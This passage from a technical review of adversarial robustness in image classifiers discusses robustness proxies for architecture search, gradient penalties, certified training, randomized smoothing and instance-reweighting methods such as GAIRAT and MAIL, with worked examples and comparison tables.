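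Similar correlations again led to different choices. Feng and colleagues used the reversed MGM to search the DARTS space and trained the winner. It had 49.07% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 2.9 points less than the network they selected with their own proxy in the same comparison. On Tiny-RobustBench, changing h from 50 to 5 left tau at 0.33 but changed the top-ranked network, and robust accuracy under seven-step PGD fell from 42.93% to 41.90%. The paper does not give the robust accuracy of the best of the 223 networks, so the selection regret can't be calculated from the paper, though it would be easy to calculate from the dataset.

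The proxy also has a known bias toward architectures with no skip connections in their main cell, which made up most of the 100 highest-scoring architectures out of 1,000. Such networks are often hard to train, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy may overrate them because it is computed only from the starting weights. The cell that won the CIFAR-10 search has two skip connections, but another search could easily select an architecture that trains badly. Fully training several high-scoring candidates would guard against this.

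In another test, they added noise to an operation that searches using the proxy often selected, to make it harmful. Three repeated searches then selected that operation far less often. The proxy can therefore detect an obviously damaged component, which is easier than ranking sound architectures.

### Do rankings from ordinary training carry over?

Adversarial training is slow, so researchers would like to compare architectures using ordinarily trained networks. In 2023, Jung and colleagues published a dataset covering the 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a small search space. They attacked an ordinarily trained network of each architecture with FGSM, PGD, a self-adjusting version of PGD and Square Attack, at several perturbation budgets.

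Feng and colleagues computed their proxy for these architectures. At a budget of 0.1/255, tau was 0.38 for all four attacks. At larger budgets it rose as high as 0.47 for FGSM but disappeared for self-adjusting PGD and Square Attack. They attribute this to the lack of adversarial training, without which nearly all the networks fail under a strong attack and their ranking means little. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the dataset can't be used to test whether the proxy predicts resistance to strong attacks.

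A change of 0.1/255, the smallest budget, barely alters an image, so accuracy under it should be close to clean accuracy. The result at this budget therefore suggests that the proxy predicts clean accuracy on this dataset, even though its derivation assumes that the kernel term favours robustness at the expense of clean accuracy.

Comparing architectures that different researchers trained in different ways also tests whether rankings carry over. Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks that had ordinary training, using a perturbation size of 8/255. Four of these architectures also appear in the comparison by Feng and colleagues.

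| Architecture | Ordinary training, 10-step PGD (%) | Adversarial training, 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.27 | 45.86 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.06 | 50.49 |
| PDARTS | 9.31 | 51.32 |
| DARTS | 7.09 | 50.45 |

Only two of the six pairs are in the same order in both columns, so tau is −0.33. PDARTS is far behind both hand-designed networks after ordinary training but ahead of them after adversarial training. These results show that one can't assume the order stays the same, but four networks from two studies can't establish a general rule, especially since the ResNet-18 in the second column seems to have been poorly trained.

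The figures for ordinary training may not measure robustness well. An undefended network normally fails on almost every image at 8/255, so the 24% for ResNet-18 may partly reflect an attack that got stuck before finding adversarial examples.

The same caution applies to the main conclusion of Devaguptapu and colleagues, that hand-designed networks are more robust on larger and harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the best searched architecture kept 66.08% accuracy under FGSM, against 53.53% for the best hand-designed one. Under PGD, the best hand-designed architecture did better, with 26.21% against 11.10%. On ImageNet, hand-designed networks did better under every attack. On Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the hand-designed DenseNet-169 and VGG-16 also clearly beat the searched architectures.

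Most of these architectures came from searches for clean accuracy, and none were adversarially trained. When Feng and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with a fast form of adversarial training, the searched architectures DARTS and PDARTS had 8.53% and 8.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 7.91% for ResNet-18 and 3.72% for DenseNet-121. Hand-designed networks may therefore be the better choice without adversarial training, but few people who need robustness would omit it.

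Devaguptapu and colleagues also sampled cells at random from the DARTS space, trained several small networks built from them and combined their outputs. They report that this improved robustness to PGD by nearly 12% without any architecture search. This result is another reason to compare every search with random choices from the same space.

### How much the architecture matters

The training procedure can affect robustness more than the choice among good architectures. Under 100-step PGD with the same attack budget, a ResNet-18 kept 45.10% accuracy in the study by Guo and colleagues and 51.5% in the one by Liu and colleagues. That 6.4-point gap is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the second ResNet-18 and the best of the 16 networks from the searches with a surrogate. Taking a baseline from another paper can therefore make an improvement from training look like an improvement from the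 architecture.

A poor architecture can still make a network less robust. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the small, hand-designed MobileNet-V2 kept 47.8%, nearly 5 points less than the best network from their searches. Some of the 1,000 subnetworks that Guo and colleagues sampled also fell far below the average, even though they shared weights and had the same fine-tuning. As with flatness, an estimate could therefore help remove bad candidates even if it can't pick the best of the rest.

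A developer could use a zero-cost proxy to discard the lowest-scoring architectures, then adversarially train a few of the others. The training would take far more compute than the scoring.

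## Putting a robustness estimate into the training loss

An architecture search uses the estimate only to choose a design, and training then sets the weights. When the estimate is part of the training loss, gradient descent adjusts every weight to increase the estimated robustness. Some of these adjustments make the network more robust, while others increase the estimate only by exploiting its errors.

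The general objective is

min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + λ·P(θ, x, y) ],

where L is the ordinary task loss, P is a penalty that shrinks as the estimated robustness grows, and λ sets the balance between them. P has to meet three conditions:

- It must change smoothly with the weights. Robust accuracy does not, because it is a count of images and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it the same.
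- It must take little computation. Training for 200 epochs on 50,000 images requires ten million evaluations, which would take the C&W attack about 2.8 years at 8.8 seconds per image.
- It must be recomputed as the weights change.

An estimate used to select networks only has to rank them correctly. If it is used in the training loss, following its gradient also has to make the network more robust, and a high correlation between estimated and actual robustness across trained networks doesn't guarantee this.

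In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found that the saliency maps of robust ImageNet networks resembled the edges in the image. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a class's score, regardless of the direction of the effect. The correlation between maps and edges, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.56 for robust networks and −0.45 for an ordinary network. They therefore trained a network to match its saliency maps to the edges. The maps came to match, but the network did not become robust. Because the map ignores signs, the network could match the edges with gradients that flip between positive and negative from pixel to pixel.

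Matching the signed gradients to the edges worked better, giving 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This network's saliency maps resembled edges more closely than those of an adversarially trained network (0.61 against 0.56), but it was 21 points less accurate under attack.

### An early warning

Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues had found a similar problem in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016). They fine-tuned an MNIST network for two rounds on adversarial examples from L-BFGS, an early minimum-perturbation attack. They then measured its robustness with the same attack and with their own method. Their method uses linear programming to find the closest adversarial example within the region around an image where the network is linear. The table gives the share of test images for which each method found an adversarial example within an L∞ distance of 20/255.

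| Network | Found by L-BFGS (%) | Found by linear programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 7.15 |
| Fine-tuned against L-BFGS | 0.99 | 6.97 |
| Fine-tuned against linear programming | 1.12 | 5.03 |

The first fine-tuned network had 25% fewer vulnerable images than the original when measured with L-BFGS, but only 2.5% fewer when measured with linear programming. Fine-tuning against linear programming, the stronger method, reduced the number by 30% when measured with linear programming and by 15% when measured with L-BFGS. The 15% reduction is better evidence of a real improvement, because L-BFGS played no part in that fine-tuning.

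### Why a frozen predictor is a poor target

The predictor in *Predicted Robustness as QoS* is differentiable and takes almost no time to run, so it could serve as P. But if the predictor stays fixed while the classifier changes, training can raise the predicted robustness without making the classifier more robust.

Suppose that the predicted margin is 0.1 + v·φ(x), where φ(x) is the features from the classifier's second-to-last layer, and that v·φ(x) is 0.8 for some image. Doubling the weights and biases that produce these ReLU features doubles the features, and also halving the final layer's weights leaves the logits unchanged for every image. The predicted margin still rises from 0.9 to 1.7. The real predictor has several layers, but its training data contained no doubled features, so its output for them is unreliable.

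Refitting the predictor regularly would limit this, but the attacks that supply the new labels also produce adversarial examples, and one could train the classifier on those directly.

A brief search found no study that trained a classifier against a learned robustness predictor or trained the two together, though one may exist. The closest work pairs the classifier with a different kind of network. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) trains a classifier together with a generator, which turns each image into an approximate adversarial example. *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic* (2018) instead uses a critic network, based on the idea that adversarial examples for a robust classifier should look like real images of the attacker's target class. It reports better robustness than adversarial training.

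A generator is safer than a predictor because it produces an image on which one can check the classifier's answer. The generator can still miss adversarial examples, and training against it then has the same weakness as training against any weak attack.

### Penalising the input gradient

The input gradient ∇L(x) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value changes. For a small L∞ budget ε,

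max over ||δ|| ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε·||∇L(x)||₁,

where the norm on the right is the sum of the absolute entries. If the loss is 0.2 and the gradient is (0.5, −1.5), an attacker with a budget of 0.1 raises the first value and lowers the second, and the loss rises to about 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. Penalising the gradient norm therefore approximates adversarial training without running an attack.

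A network can also shrink this penalty by scaling up its logits, which is a form of gradient masking. This works only on correctly classified images, because scaling up the logits on a misclassified image increases both the loss and the gradient.

This seems to happen in practice. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average gradient norm of 3,013 over all images, but only 0.030 over the 0.25% that ten-step PGD failed to fool. AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, so PGD had probably missed adversarial examples because the gradients were so small.

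Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first evidence for the penalty by showing that networks trained with it resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. This is a fairly weak test, because an attacker with access to the network itself can usually do more damage. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found much larger gradients in undefended CIFAR-10 networks than in adversarially trained ones, but described the penalty as too slow for large networks because it requires second derivatives. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, applied the penalty to ImageNet and used attacks that need no gradients to check for gradient masking.

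Results on ImageNet remained well behind adversarial training until the 2024 study. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, with the loss

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/0.225)·||∇L(x)||₁,

where ε is 4/255 and the division by 0.225 accounts for the network's rescaled pixel values. The table compares it with ordinary training and with adversarial training that uses three-step PGD.

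| Training | Unchanged images (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 2/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) | Network passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 5 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 8 |

The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 for about 63% of the computation. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adversarial examples made for the other robust network were less effective against this network than those made with its own gradients. By contrast, a network of the same architecture trained with single-step adversarial training at one point had 52% accuracy under FGSM, the attack used to train it, but 9.78% under 100-step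 PGD.

The penalty works well only with smooth activation functions. On a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, it gave 6.82% robust accuracy, compared with 31.60% for adversarial training. Replacing the ReLUs with GELUs, a smooth alternative, raised these figures to 30.00% and 32.64%. The slope of a ReLU network is constant within each linear region and jumps at the region's edges, so the gradient of the penalty doesn't reflect a steeper region next to the image. Earlier failures of the penalty may be partly due to the networks researchers used.

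On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for adversarial training. However, the adversarial training baseline seems weak, because its ResNet had only 48.85% accuracy under PGD, well below the early-stopped ResNet18 of Rice and colleagues.

The two ImageNet networks also show that an estimate can mislead once training has optimised it. Both have an average L2 gradient norm of 0.31 on unchanged images and nearly the same loss curvature. By these measures they are equally robust, yet their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 4.5 points. As an attack moves away from the original image, the gradient grows faster in the network trained with the penalty. The penalty applies only at the original image, while adversarial training also covers nearby images.

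### Larger gradients and smaller gaps

Kim and colleagues found that networks with larger input gradients tend to have smaller robust generalization gaps. Despite the apparent conflict, this is mostly compatible with the case for the penalty, because the gap is a different quantity from robust accuracy on test images. Xu and Zhang also compare the two findings.

Undefended networks have very large gradients, but their gap is tiny because they nearly always fail under attack. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports a gap of zero for an ordinary VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and 58.90 points for an adversarially trained one.

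Undefended networks can't fully explain the correlation, because Kim and colleagues found an average tau of −0.45 between gradient norm and gap even within groups of networks trained by the same method. Overfitting could account for some of this, since they computed the gradients on training images. A network that has memorised those images is confident on them, which makes its gradients small, and memorisation also makes its gap large. But the correlation was still −0.35 among networks with similar loss on attacked training images, so part of it remains unexplained.

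On test images, smaller gradients went with slightly higher robust accuracy, which agrees with the case for the penalty.

### Enlarging the estimated margin

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) optimises the input margin itself. It minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β·Σ L(x),

where d(x) is the estimated margin. The first sum covers correctly classified images and the second covers misclassified ones. Once an image's margin exceeds d_max, enlarging it further brings no benefit.

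The margin comes from a search for the nearest adversarial example, and it is not obvious how to differentiate the result of a search. If g is the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, and x* is the nearest boundary point, then for an L2 margin

∂d/∂θ = (∂g/∂θ) / ||∇g||,

with both gradients taken at x*. In the linear example, the margin is 8/5 = 1.6. Raising the bias by 0.5 raises g by 0.5 everywhere, so the formula predicts that the margin will grow by 0.5/5 = 0.1, and it does grow to 8.5/5 = 1.7.

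MMA is in effect adversarial training with a separate budget for each image. For an image with a margin of 2/255, training with a fixed budget of 8/255 uses an adversarial example far beyond the decision boundary, while MMA uses one at the boundary. However, the search gives only an upper bound on the margin, so a change in the weights that makes the nearest adversarial example harder to find raises the estimate, as a real increase in the margin would.

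Training for larger margins can still produce robust networks. Ngnawé and colleagues found logit margins unreliable on two networks, and the more robust of the two had been trained this way.

### Training on a proven bound

Certified training minimises a verified loss, which is never below the true worst case:

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Training a network to lower its loss under attack may not lower its true worst-case loss. The verified loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training to lower it also lowers that bound.

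Most current methods compute the verified loss with interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes as central to all recent leading methods. IBP carries a range of possible values through the network in four steps.

1. Give each pixel a range with its original value μ at the centre and a radius r equal to the budget.
2. At each linear layer, compute the new centre Wμ + b and the new radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
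3. At each ReLU, apply the ReLU to both ends of the range.
4. At the output, find the smallest possible gap between the correct logit and each of the others, and compute the cross-entropy loss from these gaps.

For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a score of 8, a budget of 0.5 gives a radius of 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. The score must lie between 4.5 and 11.5, so this image is certified.

The ranges become too wide with more layers. Suppose two ReLU units both output x, which lies between 1 and 3, and the logit gap is the first unit's output minus the second's plus 1. The gap is always 1, so the network is safe. But IBP treats the units as independent and gives the gap a range of −1 to 3, so the proof fails. The true worst-case loss is 0.31, while the verified loss is 1.31.

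Training can reduce the verified loss by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter, but it can never push the verified loss below the true worst-case loss. Hiding input gradients doesn't help, because the bound doesn't use them. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the sign of every bound unchanged, so it can't turn an uncertified image into a certified one.

However, the bound has to concern the classifier's decision. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the volume of a region containing every output the network can produce for inputs within the perturbation budget. Like the Jacobian bound in DSRNA, this penalty rewards small logits. With ten classes, halving every logit reduces the volume by a factor of 1,024 without moving any decision boundary.

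### What certification costs in accuracy

Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy on unchanged images. If the absolute weights into every unit add up to 2, the radius of the units' ranges can double at each layer and grow by a factor of 1,024 over ten layers. Training therefore suppresses weights that widen the ranges, even when their effects cancel out on real images and the weights help to classify them.

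Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found the loss of clean accuracy large enough that their search at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 accepted networks with as little as 40% clean accuracy and 25% certified accuracy. The undefended CIFAR-10 network in Finlay and Oberman's study had 95.64% clean accuracy. Certification also restricts network design, because methods based on such bounds could handle few kinds of architecture until recently, according to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025).

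*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that researchers prefer IBP to tighter methods for training because its loose bounds are easier to optimise. They keep the tighter methods for verifying the finished network.

Newer methods recover some accuracy by mixing proofs with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

α·(verified loss) + (1 − α)·(loss under attack),

and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an adversarial example, so its training loss is no longer a true upper bound. A network could exploit such a loss as it could any heuristic. The guarantee comes from a complete verifier, which checks each test image after training.

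Kaulen and colleagues compared these methods with two older ones, IBP and CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with tighter linear bounds. They ran 300 trials for each method on each benchmark to find the method's best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR beat the best earlier results by more than a point on both measures. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP beat the earlier results by about two points. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best combinations, and the differences were modest. Progress at this larger budget has been marginal since the introduction of IBP training.

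Some of the reported progress also came from tuning hyperparameters on the test set, which is common in this field. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. After tuning on the test set, each proof is still valid for its own image, but the share of certified images overstates how well the network will do on new ones.

The hyperparameter search is a good use of a robustness estimate. It compared settings using fast verifiers, which miss some provably robust images but never certify a vulnerable one, and used complete verification only on the leading settings. Cutting the time limit for complete verification from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total time for MTL-IBP at a perturbation radius of 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208 and left the set of best combinations of settings unchanged.

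### Training for a larger certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives a different kind of guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. If p₁ is the probability of that class and p₂ that of the runner-up, no change with an L2 norm below

R = (σ/2)·[ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. As *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes, replacing p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p₁, simplifies this to σ·Φ⁻¹(p₁). With σ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Since p₁ comes from random samples, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. It also applies to the majority vote rather than to the network's answer on a single image.

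*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) puts this radius into the training loss. For correctly classified images, it adds

λ·max(R₀ − R, 0)

to the classification loss, so a radius beyond R₀ earns nothing more. Votes do not change smoothly with the weights, so MACER averages the network's class probabilities over a few noisy copies. The radius in training is therefore an estimate, and a separate certification with many more samples provides the guarantee.

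The average certified radius can be misleading even when the radius for every image is valid. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. A classifier that gives every image the same class is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes, but because its answer never changes, its radius on images of that class is limited only by the number of samples.

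The formula also rewards progress on easy images far more than on hard ones. With σ = 0.5, raising p₁ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.38 to the radius, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.13. Sun and colleagues found that existing training strategies raised the average radius but consistently made networks less robust on hard images. They matched these gains in average radius with methods such as discarding hard images, and achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10. The share of images certified at a stated radius is a safer measure for comparison, because a larger radius on an already certified image can't make up for a failure on another.

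Predicting the radius to save time removes the guarantee. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) compares predicted radii with sampled ones for three networks at two noise levels. The prediction was too high for 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. A classifier trained to raise such a prediction could exploit the predictor's errors, just as it could with a frozen margin predictor.

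## Using estimated robustness to weight or choose training examples

Researchers can use a robustness estimate to weight training images or to choose which ones the network trains on, without adding the estimate to the loss as a penalty. Weighting is usually meant to raise robust accuracy, while choosing a subset is usually meant to reach the same robust accuracy with less computation. Any claimed saving has to account for the computation needed to produce the estimate.

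### Do vulnerable images deserve more effort?

Adversarial training normally gives every image the same weight. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that this wastes a network's limited capacity. Large networks can fit unchanged CIFAR-10 images completely, but those trained in the paper hardly reached zero error on adversarial examples within 100 epochs. As training continued, more images withstood a ten-step attack, and these images made up a growing share of the training signal. Training further on them mostly reinforces what the network already does, and does little for images near a decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues see this as a cause of robust overfitting.

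Vulnerable images are also more common in some classes than in others. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) cites an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified about 59% of attacked ship images but only 17% of attacked cat images. After ordinary training, the same architecture correctly classifies 96% of unchanged ship images and 89% of unchanged cat images.

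It may also make sense to spend less effort on vulnerable images. An image may lie near a decision boundary because it is ambiguous, or because the network cannot learn to classify it robustly at the given perturbation budget, however long it trains. Bartoldson and colleagues found that many of the attacked images their best network misclassified were ambiguous. Giving extra weight to similar training images would teach the network labels that people would not choose.

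Friendly adversarial training (FAT) is based on this view. It stops the attack once the network gives a wrong answer, or a few steps later, so vulnerable images get fewer attack steps and milder adversarial examples. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 with FAT on CIFAR-10. It had 87.97% accuracy on unchanged images and 43.90% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.86% and 44.90% for ordinary adversarial training. Using milder attacks on vulnerable images therefore raised clean accuracy by about 3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1 point. MMA training also uses milder attacks on vulnerable images.

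A more recent method, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), gives less weight to extreme outliers among the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, the weighting raised its robustness measure from 63.98% to 67.12%, and adding the same weights to PGD adversarial training raised the measure from 58.99% to 62.21%. The measure is based on how often changes to an image fool the network. In Mu and Lim's comparison, a measure of this kind ranked networks in nearly the opposite order from a PGD attack, so these gains are weak evidence about how the networks would perform against AutoAttack.

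### GAIRAT: turning attack steps into weights

GAIRAT, a method by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, gives more weight to vulnerable images. It estimates an image's distance from the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to make the classifier mislabel it.

1. Attack the image with K steps of PGD, where K is 10. Before each step, check whether the network still classifies the image correctly, and count the checks it passes. This count is κ.
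2. Convert the count into a weight,

w = [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5·(1 − 2κ/K) ) ] / 2,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and λ shifts the curve. The main experiments use λ = 0.

3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch.
4. Multiply each image's loss on its adversarial example by the resulting share, add up the products and update the network to lower the total.

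Suppose a batch contains three images. The attack changes the classifier's prediction for image A after two steps and for image B after five, while image C passes all ten checks.

| Image | κ | Weight w | Share of the batch | Loss on the adversarial example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.998 | 66.6% | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 0.500 | 33.4% | 1.2 |
| C | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.003% | 0.3 |

With equal weights, the batch loss would be the average, 1.17. GAIRAT gives 0.666 × 2.0 + 0.334 × 1.2, or 1.73, because image C now has almost no effect on training. Image A's weight is about 22,000 times image C's.

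GAIRAT keeps all weights equal for the first 60 of 120 epochs, because κ means little before the network has learned reasonable boundaries. The count requires almost no extra computation, since adversarial training runs the attack anyway. But GAIRAT doesn't save computation, because it attacks image C for all ten steps before multiplying that image's loss by almost zero, so its only possible benefit is higher robust accuracy.

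### Why the original gains looked convincing

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT had a median accuracy of 57.81% under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training. Under PGD+, a stronger version that makes five 40-step attempts from different random starting points, GAIRAT had 55.61% accuracy and ordinary adversarial training 51.28%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. They also increased the number of PGD steps to 100 and found that the results had levelled off.

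All these tests used PGD with cross-entropy loss, the same kind of attack that produced the training examples and the step counts. Running more steps can show that this attack has converged, but another attack may still find adversarial examples that it misses. The best checkpoints were also chosen by their accuracy under 20-step PGD on test images, which favoured networks that resist this attack.

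Results in the same paper were weaker against some other attacks. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues applied their weights to TRADES, accuracy rose by 6.9 points under 20-step PGD but by only 2.4 under PGD+. They report in an appendix that a ResNet-18's accuracy fell to around 40% under C&W. They attribute this drop to the mismatch between PGD training and the C&W attack, and acknowledge in their conclusion that GAIRAT does not resist all attacks equally well.

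The paper also includes one AutoAttack comparison, between networks trained with 500,000 additional images. The weighted version had 59.64% robust accuracy, and an earlier method that used the same images without weights had 59.53%, a difference of 11 test images in 10,000. The weighted version also trained on C&W adversarial examples, so this small gain may not come from the weights.

### The effect of rescaling the logits

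In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT and changed the PGD attack only by multiplying the network's logits by ten before computing the loss that PGD maximizes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The figures without rescaling are from the original papers.

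| Training | 20-step PGD (%) | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 (%) | PGD+ (%) | PGD+, logits × 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

Rescaling weakened the attack on the ordinarily weighted network and strengthened it on GAIRAT. The best estimate of robust accuracy is the lowest figure in each row, which is 46.08% for ordinary adversarial training and 43.27% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT's apparent advantage of 7 points therefore becomes a disadvantage of nearly 3.

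Hitaj and colleagues conclude that biasing the loss towards some images caused a subtle form of gradient masking, and that rescaling restores stronger gradients. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so the direction of the gradient probably matters more than its length. For an image with correct class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

Σ over j ≠ y of p_j·(∇z_j − ∇z_y),

where z_j is the logit of class j and p_j its probability. The attack therefore pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and the wrong classes have 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The closest competitor then receives 40% of the push. After multiplication by ten, it receives 91%, so the attack concentrates on the boundary that is easiest to reach.

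This could explain the result if GAIRAT's tiny weights leave the network with low confidence on many images. It would also explain why, as Hitaj and colleagues note, even 200 PGD steps with a very small step size barely lowered the measured accuracy, since each step would follow the same unfocused direction. Croce and Hein had to divide a network's logits instead, so an evaluator has to try several scales or use a loss that doesn't depend on scale, as one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD does.

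### MAIL: a continuous margin instead of a count

Wang, Liu and colleagues attributed GAIRAT's weakness to the step count. The count is coarse, with only whole values from 0 to 10. GAIRAT checks the image before each step, so κ is 10 whether the network first misclassifies the image after the tenth step or never does. The count also depends on the attack's path. In one of their examples, PGD failed to fool the network in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and an adjusted step size succeeded at step 15.

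Their replacement, MAIL, uses the probability margin

PM = p_y − max over j ≠ y of p_j,

which is the probability of the correct class minus that of its closest competitor, usually computed on the adversarial example. The weight before normalisation is

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( γ·(PM − β) ) ),

where γ sets how sharply the weight changes and β sets where it changes. If the adversarial example leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.6 and another class with 0.4, PM is 0.2. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8, PM is −0.7 and the image gets a larger weight.

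Wang, Liu and colleagues describe the margin as independent of the attack's path. The margin depends only on the final adversarial example, but PGD still has to find that example. If PGD misses the worst change to an image, that image gets too little weight.

The MAIL experiments on CIFAR-10 used two loss functions, with five runs for each and a perturbation budget of 8/255. MAIL-AT weights ordinary adversarial training, and MAIL-TRADES weights the robustness term of TRADES.

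| Network | Training | 100-step PGD (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary adversarial training | 48.91 | 51.61 | 44.90 |
| ResNet-18 | GAIRAT | 54.81 | 39.86 | 33.35 |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-AT | 55.25 | 48.88 | 44.22 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 52.66 | 52.30 | 48.10 |
| ResNet-18 | MAIL-TRADES | 53.68 | 52.89 | 50.60 |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary adversarial training | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
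| Wide ResNet | GAIRAT | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| Wide ResNet | MAIL-AT | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 54.88 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| Wide ResNet | MAIL-TRADES | 57.40 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

Under AutoAttack, GAIRAT is 8 to 12 points less robust than training with equal weights. MAIL-AT avoids most of this loss but still does slightly worse than equal weights on both networks, despite gains of 6 and 9 points under PGD. For each network, Kendall's tau between the PGD and AutoAttack columns is −0.2. Anyone choosing the training method by PGD would pick MAIL-AT for both networks, with a selection regret of more than 6 points.

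MAIL-TRADES is the only weighted method in the table that beats its unweighted version under AutoAttack, by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the Wide ResNet. But clean accuracy falls from 84.00% to 81.84% on the ResNet-18 and from 86.36% to 84.00% on the Wide ResNet. TRADES has a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, so a fairer test would adjust that setting until both methods have the same clean accuracy.

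The two versions of MAIL also differ greatly in how unequally they weight images. With MAIL-AT's settings (γ = 10 and β = −0.5), an image with a margin of −0.7 counts nearly 1,000 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. With MAIL-TRADES's settings (γ = 2 and β = 0), it counts only twice as much. More even weights may therefore be safer, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the loss function.

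### Vulnerability-aware weights and a 2025 successor

Fakorede and colleagues also found that GAIRAT and MAIL do well against FGSM and PGD but worse against C&W and AutoAttack. Their own weight is

w = α·exp(−γ·p_y(x))·KL( P(x), P(x′) ) + β,

where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the unchanged image x, x′ is the adversarial example, and P(x) and P(x′) are the network's class probabilities on the two images. The exponential is larger for images that the network already finds hard. The KL divergence is larger for images on which the attack changes the output a lot. The constant β keeps every weight above a minimum.

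Suppose α and γ are 1. An image with p_y = 0.9 and a divergence of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.04 before β is added, while one with p_y = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.8 gets 0.49. Setting β to 0.1 reduces the ratio between them from 12 to 1 to about 4 to 1, so the easier image keeps a meaningful influence on training. The formula treats the divergence as a constant when computing gradients, so gradient descent cannot lower the loss directly by shrinking the weight.

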